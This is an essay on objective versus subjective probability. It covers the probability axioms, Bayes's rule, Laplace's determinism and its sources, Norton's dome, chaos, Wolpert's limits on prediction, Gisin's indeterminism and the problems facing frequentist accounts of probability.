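# Is randomness in the world or in our knowledge? Objective and subjective probability, from Laplace's demon to AI risk

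## What does it mean to ask whether randomness is in the world or in our knowledge?

Probability theory is the mathematics of uncertain events, such as the throw of a die or the decay of a radium atom. Most mathematicians have used the same basic rules since the 1930s, but there is no such agreement about what a probability is. On the *objectivist reading*, a probability is a fact about the world, regardless of what anyone believes. On the *subjectivist reading*, it is the degree of belief of someone with incomplete information. The dispute is at least two centuries old, and *A unified interpretation of probability* (Vervoort, 2026) still calls it "far from being settled".

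The statistician David Spiegelhalter illustrates the difficulty with a coin in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*, first published in December 2024. He describes asking someone for the probability that a coin he is about to flip will land heads, and getting some version of "half" as the answer. He then flips the coin, looks at it, covers it and asks for the probability of heads now. Most people hesitate, then grudgingly repeat "half".

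Before the toss, the probability seems to describe the coin. Afterwards, the coin has landed and Spiegelhalter knows which way up, so the same probability can describe only the other person's ignorance. Statisticians call uncertainty *aleatory*, from the Latin for dice, when they attribute it to chance in a process, and *epistemic* when they attribute it to missing knowledge. The philosopher Ian Hacking called probability "Janus-faced" because it covers both.

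But the first "half" may not have described the coin. Someone who thinks the push of the thumb and the state of the air determine how a coin lands will reply that the number described ignorance all along, and that covering the coin only made this obvious. Spiegelhalter has a simpler reason for doubt, because he sometimes uses a coin with two heads, so his audience's "half" depended on their trust in him.

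### The rules of probability

Both sides use the same mathematics. The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov gave it its standard form in 1933, and Alan Hájek sets it out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002). Write P(A) for the probability of an event A, and Ω for the set of all possible outcomes. Then:

- P(A) ≥ 0. No event has a negative probability.
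- P(Ω) = 1. It is certain that one of the possible outcomes will occur.
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B), provided that A and B cannot both happen.

With a fair die, each face has probability 1/6, so an even number has probability 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/2. When two events overlap, adding their probabilities counts the overlap twice, so we subtract it once. The probability of "odd, or less than 4" is 1/2 + 1/2 − 2/6 = 4/6, because 1 and 3 belong to both events.

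The *conditional probability* of A given B is the probability of A on the supposition that B holds:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), where P(B) is greater than 0.

The probability that the die shows 1, given that it shows an odd number, is (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3. Now, "A and B" is the same event as "B and A", so P(A | B) × P(B) must equal P(B | A) × P(A). Dividing gives Bayes's rule, here for a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E:

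P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Suppose a member of Spiegelhalter's audience suspects a trick and assigns a probability of 1/10 to the coin having two heads. This is her *prior*, the credence she holds before she sees the evidence. The coin then lands heads. A two-headed coin was certain to land heads and a fair coin had probability 1/2 of doing so, so the overall probability of heads was P(E) = 1 × 1/10 + 1/2 × 9/10 = 11/20. Bayes's rule gives her a new credence of (1 × 1/10) / (11/20) = 2/11, or about 0.18. A second head raises her credence to 4/13, about 0.31, and a fifth consecutive head raises it to 32/41, about 0.78. A tail at any point would reduce it to zero.

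Bayes's rule is a theorem, but people dispute where its inputs may come from. For a subjectivist, the 1/10 is how strongly the woman suspects a trick. An objectivist has more trouble with it, since the coin in Spiegelhalter's hand either has two heads or does not. If he had picked the coin blindly from a bag of ten with one trick coin in it, the 1/10 could describe the draw. The example also goes beyond the theorem when the woman, having seen heads, adopts P(H | E) as her new credence in H. That step relies on a rule for changing one's mind, which Kolmogorov's axioms do not contain.

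The axioms don't define what a probability is, either. They assign 1 to the certain event and 0 to the impossible one, but leave the other starting numbers open. Hájek also points out that length, area and mass obey the same axioms when suitably scaled, though they aren't probabilities.

### Chance, credence, determinism and predictability

*Chances*, if they exist, are probabilities that belong to the world itself. Nina Emery, in *Chance and Determinism*, requires that a chance not depend on our evidence, on what sort of creatures we are, or on how we reason. A *credence* is a degree of belief, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Chance and credence can differ. When Spiegelhalter is about to toss the two-headed coin, his audience's credence in heads may be 1/2 while the chance, if there is one, is 1.

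*Determinism* is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that follows. The state must be complete because something outside a smaller region can later affect what happens inside it. Carl Hoefer, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, imagines a woman who looks up, notices Sirius and decides to stay outside a little longer. The state of the solar system a month earlier did not fix her decision, because the starlight that prompted it had not yet reached the solar system.

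A process is *predictable* if some actual or possible predictor could work out what follows. People often confuse predictability with determinism, and the philosopher Karl Popper even defined determinism in terms of it. But a deterministic system can be unpredictable to everyone inside the world, because tiny differences in its starting state may grow into large ones, and no such predictor can measure perfectly or compute without limit. A chance process can also be largely predictable. In *Probability and Randomness*, Antony Eagle describes a game in which someone repeatedly rolls two dice, writing down 1 for a double six and 0 for anything else. Even if the dice are purely chancy, a person who always bets on 0 will be right about 35 times in 36.

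### Random processes and random sequences

The word "random" is also ambiguous, since it can describe either how an outcome came about or what a series of outcomes looks like. Eagle therefore distinguishes a *random process*, which involves genuine chance, from what he calls a *random product*, which is a disorderly series of outcomes, however it arose. When the outcomes come in order, as with coin tosses, the product is a *random sequence*.

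Mathematicians have an exact measure of disorder. A sequence is random if it has no description much shorter than itself, where a description is a set of instructions from which a computer could reproduce the sequence. A thousand digits alternating between 0 and 1 have a very short description, "write 01 five hundred times". For most sequences of that length, no description is much shorter than the list of digits. This follows from a counting argument, which Eagle gives in general form in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness*. There are 2^1000 sequences of a thousand binary digits, but fewer than 2^991 possible descriptions of 990 binary digits or fewer. So fewer than one sequence in 500 has a description that saves ten or more digits.

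This definition involves neither chance nor anyone's knowledge. A sequence can look patternless and still fail to meet it. The Champernowne sequence, for example, joins the binary numerals in order (0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on) to give 011011100... In the long run, every block of digits appears as often as any other block of the same length, but a one-line instruction generates the whole sequence, so it is not random. The pseudorandom numbers that computers use are a more sophisticated example. They pass practical tests for disorder, but a short program generates them.

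A random process need not yield a random sequence. A fair coin can land heads a hundred times in a row. The chance of that is 1/2^100, the same as for any other particular series of a hundred tosses, but this series has a very short description, "a hundred heads". The double-six game routinely produces sequences that are easy to compress, because they consist of long runs of 0s with an occasional 1.

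Eagle's example of the opposite case, a random sequence without chance, is the baker's transformation. It stretches a square to twice its width and half its height, as if rolling out dough, then cuts off the right half and stacks it on the left to make a square again. We repeat this and note before each round whether a given point is in the left half or the right. If we write the point's horizontal position as a binary fraction, a first digit of 0 means "left" and a 1 means "right", and each round removes the first digit and moves the others up one place. A point that starts at 0.1011... is therefore on the right, then the left, then the right twice. The record of lefts and rights is just the digits of the starting position. For almost all starting positions, those digits form a random sequence, under a definition extended to endless sequences, even though each position of the point completely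 determines the next.

The chance might lie in the choice of the starting point. Eagle replies that even then, at most the first outcome would happen by chance, since the rest follow from it. That is right if we ask about chance again at every step. If we ask only once, before there is a starting point, we could still call the whole record a product of chance, though we would have to explain what process picked the point.

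Eagle (2005) had earlier proposed instead, in *Randomness is Unpredictability*, that calling a process random means calling it unpredictable in a certain way. This fits much scientific usage, but it puts randomness in our knowledge by definition, because it makes randomness depend on what predictors know. It also leaves open whether there are chances. The dispute about the coin concerns randomness in the process sense, and the examples above show that no record of outcomes, however disorderly, can prove that a process is random in that sense.

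### Is nature deterministic, and what do probability statements mean?

Asking whether randomness is in the world or in our knowledge raises two questions. The first is whether nature is deterministic, which is a question about the laws of physics. Hoefer reports that there is no agreement on the answer, or even on whether anyone could know it. The second is what people mean, or ought to mean, when they state a probability.

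*Two faces of probability*, on the Cambridge website Understanding Uncertainty, retells an example of Laplace's that isolates the question of what probability means. You know that a coin is biased, but not which way. If probability is a degree of belief, the probability of heads is 1/2, since you have no reason to favour either side. If it is a property of the coin, you know only that it is not 1/2. Two people could give these different answers while agreeing on all the physics, including whether the world is deterministic. Spiegelhalter likewise declines to take sides on whether the everyday world is deterministic, because one would have to define objective probability either way.

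Since there are two questions, there are four combinations of answers, and each has had its defenders.

| | Probabilities are facts about the world | Probabilities are degrees of belief |
|---|---|---|
| **Nature is deterministic** | Defenders of deterministic chance | Laplace |
| **Nature is not deterministic** | Popper | The QBists |

Laplace, a French mathematician who did most of his work on probability in the decades around 1800, held that the present state of the universe fixes its future and that probability measures our ignorance. His place in the table is debatable. He defined a probability as the share of favourable cases among "equally possible" cases, and Vervoort counts that definition as objective. But Laplace explained "equally possible" as "equally uncertain" to us, which makes the probability depend on what somebody knows.

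Popper disagreed with him on both points. He argued that the universe is not deterministic, and in 1957 he proposed that probabilities are propensities, tendencies of a physical set-up to produce certain outcomes. *Single-case probabilities* (1991) recommends this as the only objectivist account that makes proper sense of the probability of a single event.

The two remaining combinations are less familiar. Many people feel that determinism leaves no room for chance, and Popper agreed. In Emery's example, if it is determined that the horse Always Dreaming will win the Kentucky Derby, it makes no sense to give Classic Empire a chance of 1/2. But a growing number of philosophers, including Barry Loewer, Jenann Ismael and Hoefer, hold that a deterministic world can have chances between 0 and 1. Their main argument is that probabilities help explain things that nobody's beliefs could explain,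 such as why a gas spreads through a box. They need not think that our own world is deterministic, only that it could have chances if it were.

The QBists, physicists and philosophers whose name comes from "quantum Bayesianism", reject the opposite inference, from an open world to objective probabilities. According to *QBism and the Greeks* (2014), the outcome of a measurement comes into being in the act of measuring; the measurement does not reveal a value that was already there. Still, the QBists take the probability of that outcome to be a personal degree of belief, and *QBism, Polishing Some Points* (2025) denies that it is "something out in the world that can be right or wrong".

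Objective Bayesianism belongs in the right-hand column of this table, despite its name. Both subjective and objective Bayesians treat probabilities as credences and revise them by Bayes's rule. Subjective Bayesians require only that a person's credences obey the axioms and be revised by this rule. Objective Bayesians add further requirements, with the aim that people who share the same evidence should also share the same credence. "Objective" here means that the credence is not up to the individual, not that it is a chance. On Emery's strict definition, even a perfectly rational person's credence is not a chance, because it depends on that person's evidence.

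*Quantum Probabilities Are Objective Degrees of Epistemic Justification* (2024) applies a version of this position to quantum physics, tying quantum probabilities to what a person has reason to believe. The paper reports that QBists, by contrast, deny that these probabilities prescribe what anyone should believe. The philosopher Timothy Williamson, whom Hájek quotes, gives a case in which a claim's probability on the evidence differs sharply from its chance. The evidence so far may count against a suggested law of nature that in fact holds, and therefore has a chance of 1 of being true. New evidence could raise the law's probability on the evidence but would not change its chance.

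## What did Laplace argue, and does his argument hold?

Laplace held both that nature is deterministic and that probabilities measure our ignorance, and he argued from the first claim to the second. The argument opens his *Essay on probabilities*, published in 1814 and based on a lecture he gave in 1795. In its best-known passage, he imagines an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant, and can carry out any calculation. It could derive the motions of the largest bodies and the lightest atom from a single formula, and "nothing would be uncertain" to it, past or future. Later writers called this intelligence a "demon", a word Laplace never used.

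People usually quote the passage on its own, as a statement about physics. In the book it is one step in an argument about probability, which runs roughly like this:

1. Nothing comes into existence without a cause that produces it. Laplace calls this the principle of sufficient reason, considers it evident, and applies it even to the freest human choices.
2. So the present state of the universe is the effect of the state before it and the cause of the state after it.
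3. So an intelligence that knew the present state completely, and could calculate without limit, would know the whole past and future.
4. So nothing happens by chance. People who attribute an event to chance are only expressing their "ignorance of the true causes".
5. Human beings will always remain infinitely far from such an intelligence. They know some things and not others, so they need a calculus of probability.

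The need for a calculus of probability is the safest part of Laplace's argument, because it hardly depends on the rest. Even if some events had no cause, people would still be ignorant of the causes of many others and would want a way to reason about them. Laplace needs determinism only for the stronger claim that chance is nothing but ignorance. That claim also requires that an event which is already settled cannot have a chance between 0 and 1. He gives no argument for this, and the philosophers who defend deterministic chance deny it.

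Laplace draws some evidence for determinism itself from astronomy. In 1456 a comet with a long tail terrified Europe. Edmond Halley later recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same one, and predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how much Jupiter and Saturn would disturb it, and predicted that it would pass closest to the sun near the beginning of April 1759. It did so in mid-March. Laplace infers that the same regularity "doubtless" exists in all phenomena, and that a molecule of air follows a path as certain as a planet's. This induction has some force, because many events that seemed lawless had turned out to have calculable causes. But the comet was close to the most favourable case available, since it was a single body moving through nearly empty space under one known force.

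### Where Laplace got his determinism

Van Strien (2014), in *Continuity, Causality and Determinism in Mathematical Physics*, argues that Laplace did not get his determinism from mechanics, although he spent much of his life on the mechanics of the solar system. The reason he gives is the principle of sufficient reason, and he mentions Leibniz by name. He never shows that the equations of mechanics have only one solution for a given starting state, and he could not have, because the relevant theorems came later. His famous passage about the demon also leaves out part of what the demon would have to know, since it mentions forces and positions but not velocities. Two balls at the same height have different futures if one is rising and the other is falling.

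Laplace had held this view since at least 1773, when he gave a lecture, printed in 1776, that imagined an intelligence that grasped all the relations between the beings of the universe and could determine their positions and motions at any time. He didn't mention forces or calculation there. He was not the first to imagine such a mind. Leibniz wrote in 1702 that if the world were a finite number of atoms obeying mechanical laws, a sufficiently exalted finite mind could predict everything in it, though he thought the world was not like that and only an infinite mind could predict it. Baron d'Holbach wrote in 1770 that a geometer who knew all the forces in a whirlwind of dust could demonstrate that each particle moves exactly as it must. He then said the same of the thoughts and passions of people in a revolution, which eighteenth-century physics had not shown.

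The most careful early version of the argument came from the Jesuit mathematician Roger Boscovich in 1758, as van Strien (2021) reports in *Was physics ever deterministic?*. Boscovich thought that matter consists of points which attract or repel one another. He wrote that a brilliant enough mind could predict all that necessarily followed if it knew the law of forces and the position, velocity and direction of every point at one instant. He required the force to vary continuously with distance, and he made an exception for motions that arise from free will. Few people noticed his version, and Laplace's became famous only after the physiologist Emil Du Bois-Reymond popularised it in an 1872 lecture.

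Laplace's conclusion does not follow from sufficient reason alone. Even if everything has a cause, a cause might have more than one possible effect, or the whole cause of an event might not lie in the state of the world just before it. Van Strien fills this gap with Leibniz's *law of continuity*, the principle that nature makes no leaps. Formey and d'Alembert, who wrote the entry on it in the French *Encyclopédie*, derived it from sufficient reason. They argued that the reason for a thing's present state can only lie in its previous state. If the thing jumped from one state to another, nothing in the old state would explain why it arrived at this new one and not at some other. So each state must lead into the next without a gap, just as a traveller between two cities has to cover the road between them. In a 1768 book that Laplace almost certainly read, the mathematician Condorcet described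 his own all-knowing intelligence and explicitly based it on this law.

Van Strien thinks Laplace's view was more than a prejudice. Nobody had yet found a real process that conflicted with determinism, and it was reasonable to expect the equations of astronomy to have unique solutions. But Laplace gives no proof that everything has a cause.

### When does a starting state allow only one motion?

The obvious way to repair the argument is to drop the metaphysics and rely on Newton's laws. For a body of mass 1 that moves along a line, Newton's second law reads

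d²x/dt² = F(x),

where x is the body's position, t is the time and F(x) is the force on the body at that position. The left-hand side is the acceleration. The present state of the body is its position and velocity at one moment. If Newton's law is to fix what happens next, only one motion x(t) may satisfy the equation and begin in that state.

In the 1820s Augustin-Louis Cauchy showed that there is only one such motion if F is smooth enough. In 1876 Rudolf Lipschitz found a weaker condition that is still sufficient. There must be some fixed number K such that, for any two positions x₁ and x₂,

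|F(x₁) − F(x₂)| ≤ K |x₁ − x₂|.

This means that the force at two places may differ by at most K times the distance between them. The pull of an ordinary spring meets this condition because it grows in proportion to the stretch. The force F(x) = √x fails it near zero. Between 0 and 0.01 the force rises by 0.1, ten times the distance, and between 0 and 0.0001 it rises by 0.01, a hundred times the distance. The ratio grows without limit closer to zero, so no K is large enough. Since √x is continuous, Boscovich's requirement of a continuous force was not quite enough.

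Laplace had some reason to be wary here, since in 1772 he had published work on differential equations that have extra, "singular" solutions. In 1806 his former student Siméon Denis Poisson described a body under a force that leads to such an equation. According to the equation, the body could either stay where it was or start moving at an arbitrary time. Poisson thought that one had to pick the right solution, and he expected the body to stay put because no force acts on it at its starting point. That is sensible, but it relies on his judgement of what bodies do, because the equation allows both outcomes.

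### Norton's dome

The philosopher John Norton found a way to produce such a force with nothing more exotic than gravity. Norton (2008), in *The Dome*, describes a point-sized ball that rests on top of a frictionless dome. (The physicist Joseph Boussinesq had described a similar dome in 1879, and thought that a vital principle or the human will might decide what happened on it.) Let r be the ball's distance from the top, measured along the surface, and let g be the acceleration due to gravity. Norton shapes the dome so that at distance r the surface lies (2/3g) r^(3/2) below the top. In suitable units, gravity then pulls the ball outward along the slope with a force of √r, and Newton's second law becomes

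d²r/dt² = √r.

The ball starts at rest at the top. One solution is r(t) = 0 for all t, in which the ball rests there for ever. But for any time T whatever, there is also this one:

- r(t) = 0 up to time T
- r(t) = (t − T)^4/144 from time T onwards

We can check this by differentiating (t − T)^4/144 twice. The acceleration is 12(t − T)²/144, or (t − T)²/12, which is also the square root of (t − T)^4/144. So the ball can sit still for a minute or a century, then slide off in any direction, and obey Newton's second law throughout.

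This is consistent with Newton's first law, though it looks like a violation. The law says that a body at rest stays at rest unless a force acts on it. At time T the ball is still at the top, where there is no force, and its acceleration is zero. At every later moment it is on the slope, where a force acts on it. T is the last moment of rest, but there is no first moment of motion, because between T and any later moment there is another at which the ball is already moving.

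Near the top of an ordinary round hill, the outward force is proportional to the distance from the top. A ball rolling away with only the energy it gains by descending takes the same time to go from 1 millimetre to 2 as from 2 millimetres to 4. To start from exactly zero, it would need infinitely many of these doublings, and so an infinite time. On Norton's dome, the doublings take less and less time the closer they are to the top, and the total is finite. If someone pushes a ball up the dome at exactly the right speed, it therefore reaches the top in a finite time and stops. Newton's laws permit the reverse of any motion they permit, so they also permit a ball at rest on the top to start rolling spontaneously.

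The ball's position, velocity and acceleration all change continuously as it departs, but there is no sufficient reason for it to leave at T and not an hour later. The *Encyclopédie* had derived continuity from sufficient reason, but the dome shows that a motion can be continuous in these respects without having a sufficient reason.

Newton's laws assign no probabilities to the possible departure times, so a theory can fail to be deterministic without containing any chances. In a shorter web account, also titled *The Dome*, Norton explains why it is hard to add them. The dome looks the same in every direction, so it is natural to treat all directions as equally probable. All departure times are on a par too, but there are infinitely many one-second intervals in which the ball could leave. If they all had the same positive probability, the total would exceed 1, and if each had probability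 zero, the ball would never leave. A constant rate of departure, like that of radioactive decay, would give proper probabilities, but somebody would have to choose the rate, and nothing about the ball or the dome favors one rate over another.

### Is the dome really Newtonian?

Some critics think Norton has left something out of Newtonian mechanics, since its founders surely meant it to be deterministic. Norton replies that people can be wrong about what their theories imply. Adding determinism as a fourth law would not be enough either, because it would not specify which of the possible motions occurs. Other critics call the dome unphysical. Norton agrees that nobody could build one, and notes that quantum mechanics rules out placing a ball exactly at the top and exactly at rest. But he is asking what follows from Newton's laws, which are false of the real world anyway.

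A more interesting objection concerns the dome's shape. Malament (2007), in *Norton's Slippery Slope*, traces all the odd behaviour to the summit, where the dome is level but its curvature grows without limit as one approaches the top. A ball that passes over the summit flies off the surface, however slowly it is moving. On a surface without such a point, the ball's position and velocity would fix its motion, so one could restore determinism by banning surfaces that have one. Norton answers that textbooks routinely use worse surfaces, such as a table with a perfectly sharp edge, and he suspects that the critics object to the idealisation only because they dislike the result. Malament does not insist on a ban. His answer to whether Newtonian particle mechanics is deterministic is "It depends", because it is unclear what counts as a Newtonian system. Fletcher (2010), in *What Counts as a Newtonian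 System?*, likewise finds many conceptions of classical mechanics, each suited to different purposes.

The example also depends on the ball being a point. Chen and Kuo (2026), in *Finite Bodies on Norton's Dome*, prove that a rigid sphere, however small, cannot leave the top spontaneously. As the sphere begins to roll or slide off, its centre follows a curve one radius out from the dome's surface, and near the top this curve is almost an arc of a circle. Like a ball on a round hilltop, the sphere would therefore need an infinite time to get away. A slight push would still send it off, so its rest is unstable. Chen and Kuo don't present this as a general defence of determinism. Their proof does not cover some bodies, such as one standing on a sharp tip, and a point-sized ball can still leave spontaneously.

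Determinism also fails in a case that doesn't involve the dome. Newtonian mechanics sets no upper limit on speed. The mathematician Jeff Xia proved that, with five point masses and no force but gravity, a particle can accelerate enough to disappear to infinity in a finite time. In reverse, the particle arrives from infinitely far away. An empty Newtonian universe might thus stay empty, or it might contain five particles at every later moment. Malament thinks that whether this counts as a failure of determinism again depends on a definition, in this case whether a system has to keep the same number of particles.

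I would not draw from any of this that real balls move off by themselves, and Norton does not either.

The examples rely on perfect points, perfect rigidity or unlimited speed, but they show that Newton's laws imply determinism only with further conditions, and that people who add these conditions usually do so because they already expect determinism. This fits Van Strien's conclusion that for physicists of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, determinism was more often an expectation than an established result.

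### Determinism without prediction

Even if the present state fixes the future, it might not be possible for anyone to work the future out. Laplace never said that human beings could do what the intelligence he imagined does, though critics sometimes treat chaos as a refutation of him. In a memoir of 1772 he wrote that the equations for the planets' motions were so complicated that there was no hope of ever solving them exactly.

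A system is *chaotic* if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. The solar system is an example. The astronomer Jacques Laskar estimated in 1989 that an error in the planets' positions grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 5 million years. An error of one metre would grow to nearly 500,000 kilometres, more than the distance from the Earth to the Moon, in 100 million years. If astronomers measured the starting positions a thousand times more accurately, the error would take only about 35 million years longer to reach the same size.

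Three bodies of similar mass can be far harder to predict. Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen (2020), in *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length*, simulated 1,212 systems of three equal masses that start at rest and fall towards one another. Newton's equations work equally well forwards and backwards in time, so reversing a simulation tests its accuracy. They ran each system forward until one body escaped for good, then reversed all the velocities and ran it for the same length of time. If the calculation is accurate enough, the bodies return to where they started.

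At roughly the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic, about half the systems failed to return. The team then reduced the permitted error step by step, down to 10^−70. More systems passed, but each tenfold gain in accuracy removed only about 6 or 7 percent of the remaining failures. The team applied the result to three black holes, each a million times as massive as the sun and roughly three light years from the others. They called up to 5 percent of such systems "fundamentally unpredictable", because these would fail the test unless the error was smaller than the Planck length, about 10^−35 metres, below which physicists do not expect current theories of space to apply.

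The bodies in these simulations started with no sideways motion. In *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems II*, Boekholt and Portegies Zwart (2023) found that systems with more rotation generally last longer and magnify errors faster. They had expected the case without rotation to be the most chaotic, because the bodies fall almost straight at each other. With a typical amount of rotation, the unpredictable share of black-hole triples rose to about 30 percent, and it reached about 50 percent for systems on smaller scales.

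These results are consistent with determinism. The simulations use deterministic equations, and the test makes sense only because an exact calculation would return every system to its starting point. An intelligence that knew the positions to infinitely many digits could predict all of these systems. The results rule out prediction by anyone who knows the positions only to some finite precision, even an extremely fine one.

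### A predictor inside the world

In *Physical limits of inference* (2008), the physicist David Wolpert found a limit on prediction that applies even to a predictor with perfect data and unlimited computing power, if the predictor is part of the world it predicts.

Suppose a computer has to announce at 11:59 whether a lamp will be on at noon, but the lamp is connected to a switch that detects the announcement and does the opposite. Whichever answer the computer announces will be wrong, and a faster computer would do no better. Yet everything in the room may be deterministic, in which case an outside observer who knew its complete state could calculate both the announcement and whether the lamp will be on.

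The computer could avoid this problem by keeping its prediction secret, but Wolpert's proof applies even then. In his proof, a predictor is any physical system that we can set up to address a yes-or-no question and that ends up in a state meaning "yes" or "no". This final state is itself a fact about the world, so we can ask the predictor whether its answer to this very question will be "no". Both "yes" and "no" would be wrong. For every predictor, there is therefore at least one question about the world that it cannot answer correctly.

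If we can set up two predictors independently, at most one of them can foresee everything the other will answer. Suppose we ask Anna's machine whether Ben's will answer "yes", and Ben's whether Anna's will answer "no". If both machines are always right, the first question requires them to give the same answer and the second requires them to give opposite answers, which is impossible.

Wolpert's results hold whether or not the laws of nature are deterministic, so they cannot settle the question of determinism. They do rule out a Laplacian intelligence made of the same matter as everything else. But Laplace did not say where his intelligence was, and it never has to communicate anything to the universe, so he could reply that it is outside the universe.

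### Do physical quantities have exact values?

Neither chaos nor Wolpert's theorem rules out the assumption that the world has an exact present state. Hoefer writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that discussions of determinism usually take this assumption for granted. The Geneva physicist Nicolas Gisin denies that the world has such a state.

Physicists represent a position by a real number, which has infinitely many digits. For almost all real numbers these digits form a random sequence, so the exact position of a single particle would contain an infinite amount of information. Gisin thinks that a finite volume of space can hold only a finite amount, and concludes that positions are not exact. In his view, the first digits of a position have definite values, but digits far enough along get theirs only as time passes, and the present state does not determine what they will be.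 In 2019 Gisin and Flavio Del Santo proposed replacing each binary digit with a tendency to turn out 0 or 1. The early digits are certain to have a particular value, and the remote ones are equally likely to have either.

In the baker's transformation, each round brings up the next binary digit of a point's starting position, which determines whether the point is on the left or the right. If only the first hundred digits have values at the start, they determine the point's side for the first hundred rounds, but nothing determines it for the hundred-and-first. The same strict rule still applies, but the point has no exact starting position for it to act on.

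Gisin's argument therefore attacks determinism itself, unlike the arguments from chaos and from Wolpert's theorem. Laskar and Boekholt's team assume an exact state that nobody can measure well enough. Wolpert allows that there may be an exact state from which no predictor inside the world can work everything out. On Gisin's view, two different futures are compatible with everything that is true now, and even Laplace's intelligence could not know a digit that does not exist yet. By the same reasoning, if positions have no values finer than the Planck length, the fate of the black holes in the three-body simulations would be undetermined as well as unpredictable.

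The weak point is the step from finite information to inexact positions. The usual reasons for thinking that a region can hold only a finite amount of information come from quantum theory and gravity, so they cannot be used to show that classical physics on its own is indeterministic. A particle might also have an exact position without containing a record of it. Nobody could write out an infinitely long description of that position, but it is not clear why this would prevent the particle from having it.

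Observation is unlikely to settle the matter, because every measurement yields only finitely many digits. Van Kampen (1991), in *Determinism and predictability*, held that Laplace's determinism can be neither verified nor falsified and therefore has "no real content". If he is right, Gisin's alternative seems to have no more content, at least within classical physics. Werndl is more hopeful. In *Determinism and Indeterminism*, she discusses several results in which deterministic and indeterministic models are observationally equivalent, but argues that indirect evidence can still give a reason to choose between them.

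## If probability is a feature of the world, which feature is it?

If observation is unlikely to settle whether nature is deterministic, objectivists must explain what a probability is without knowing the answer. If a coin really has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads, something in the world must make this true. The obvious candidate is how often the coin lands heads. Philosophers who found this unsatisfactory have looked instead to a tendency of the coin and its surroundings to produce heads, or to the laws in the best overall summary of what happens.

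### Actual frequencies

According to *finite frequentism*, the probability of an outcome is its relative frequency, the share of cases in which it occurs, in some actual, finite group. The English logician John Venn defended this view in 1876. After discussing the proportion of boys and girls among births, he concluded that "probability is nothing but that proportion". Births suit the view well because they are numerous, the proportion is stable, and anyone with access to the registers can calculate it.

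Finite frequentism has implausible consequences when the group of events is small. If someone tosses a coin just once, the relative frequency of heads is either 0 or 1, so the theory implies that the coin was certain to land as it did. A coin that is never tossed has no probability of landing heads, even though it has a diameter whether or not anyone measures it. And a coin tossed an odd number of times in total can't be fair, because heads can't come up on exactly half of the tosses.

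Large groups don't remove the difficulty. Hájek, who collects these cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that a fair coin tossed a million times is very unlikely to land heads exactly half the time. The probability is about 1 in 1,250. So the frequency will almost always differ slightly from the probability, which could not happen if they were the same thing.

Finite frequentism also yields probabilities where there seem to be none. Hájek considers a group made up of himself, the Eiffel Tower, Mount Everest and a sandcastle on Santa Monica Beach. Two of the four are under seven feet tall, but it would be odd to conclude that his probability of being under seven feet tall is 1/2.

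### The reference-class problem

The group from which we take a frequency is its *reference class*, and everyone belongs to many of them. Suppose Frank, a 50-year-old non-smoker and former miner, wants to know the probability that he will live to 80. An insurer has records of people who were alive at 50. They show that 5,500 of 10,000 men reached 80, as did 5,280 of 8,000 non-smokers of both sexes and 200 of 500 former miners. Frank belongs to all three groups, so his probability is 55, 66 or 40 percent, depending on which group we use.

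The three rates do not determine the rate for people who fit all three descriptions, so the insurer has to look it up. The records contain only 12 such people, 7 of whom reached 80. That is 58 percent, but one more death before 80 would have made it 50. If the insurer adds that Frank cycles to work and that his mother lived to 95, the class may contain nobody but Frank. Its frequency will then be 0 or 1, as with the coin tossed once.

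A frequentist can reply that Frank has no probability of reaching 80, only a probability as a man, another as a non-smoker, and so on. This is consistent, but if Frank has to decide whether to buy a pension, he still doesn't know which number to use. Hájek notes that other interpretations arguably face versions of the same problem.

### Infinite series

The mathematician Richard von Mises wanted to keep the link with frequencies without making probability depend on the accidents of a short run. He defined it for what he called a *collective*, an infinite series of outcomes of a repeatable experiment that meets two conditions:

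- The relative frequency of each outcome approaches a fixed limit as the series goes on.
- The limit stays the same in any infinite part of the series that we select by a rule, provided that the rule decides whether to include each outcome without using that outcome or any later one.

A series that alternates between heads and tails forever meets the first condition, since the frequency of heads approaches 1/2. It fails the second, because a gambler who bet only on the odd-numbered tosses would always see heads, and no such betting system can work in a collective.

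One answer is that the probability of an outcome is the limit of its frequency. This solves the problem of short runs, since a fair coin can land heads nine times in its first ten tosses without affecting the limit. But nobody tosses a coin infinitely often, so the probability has to be the limit that the frequency *would* approach if somebody did. Hájek doubts that there is any fact about what would happen if a coin never wore out and people never stopped tossing it. Even if there is, our evidence can't rule out any limit, because any finite record of tosses is compatible with all of them. A fair coin could also land heads forever, though this is extremely unlikely, and then the limit would be 1 instead of 1/2.

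The limit also depends on the order of the outcomes. The share of even numbers in 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on approaches 1/2. If we rearrange the same numbers as 1, 3, 5, 2, 7, 9, 11, 4 and so on, with an even number in every fourth place, the share approaches 1/4. Hájek imagines someone tossing a coin on a train that moves back and forth. The order of the tosses in time then differs from their order along the track, and it isn't clear why either order should matter more.

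Von Mises accepted that a single case has no probability. He wrote that the phrase "probability of death" has "no meaning at all for us" when it refers to one person. Hájek answers that on von Mises's theory the phrase also has no meaning when it refers to a billion people, since a billion is still a finite number.

Hájek has published fifteen arguments against finite frequentism and fifteen against the version with infinite series. Steeger (2022), in *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations*, replies that frequentists need not choose between the two. He borrows a distinction from John Norton, the inventor of the dome, between a limit that approximately describes finite things and an infinite thing that has the limit as a property. The ratio of a sphere's surface to its volume is 3/r, where r is the radius. As r grows, the ratio approaches zero, so zero approximates the ratio well for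 very large spheres, even though there is no infinite sphere. In the same way, 1/2 can approximate the frequency of heads in long but finite runs, and the strange behaviour of infinite series is only a reason not to use them as models. This answers the problem of order well, but it doesn't help much with Frank's case, because Steeger aims only to explain the probabilities that describe roughly stable frequencies in repeated trials.

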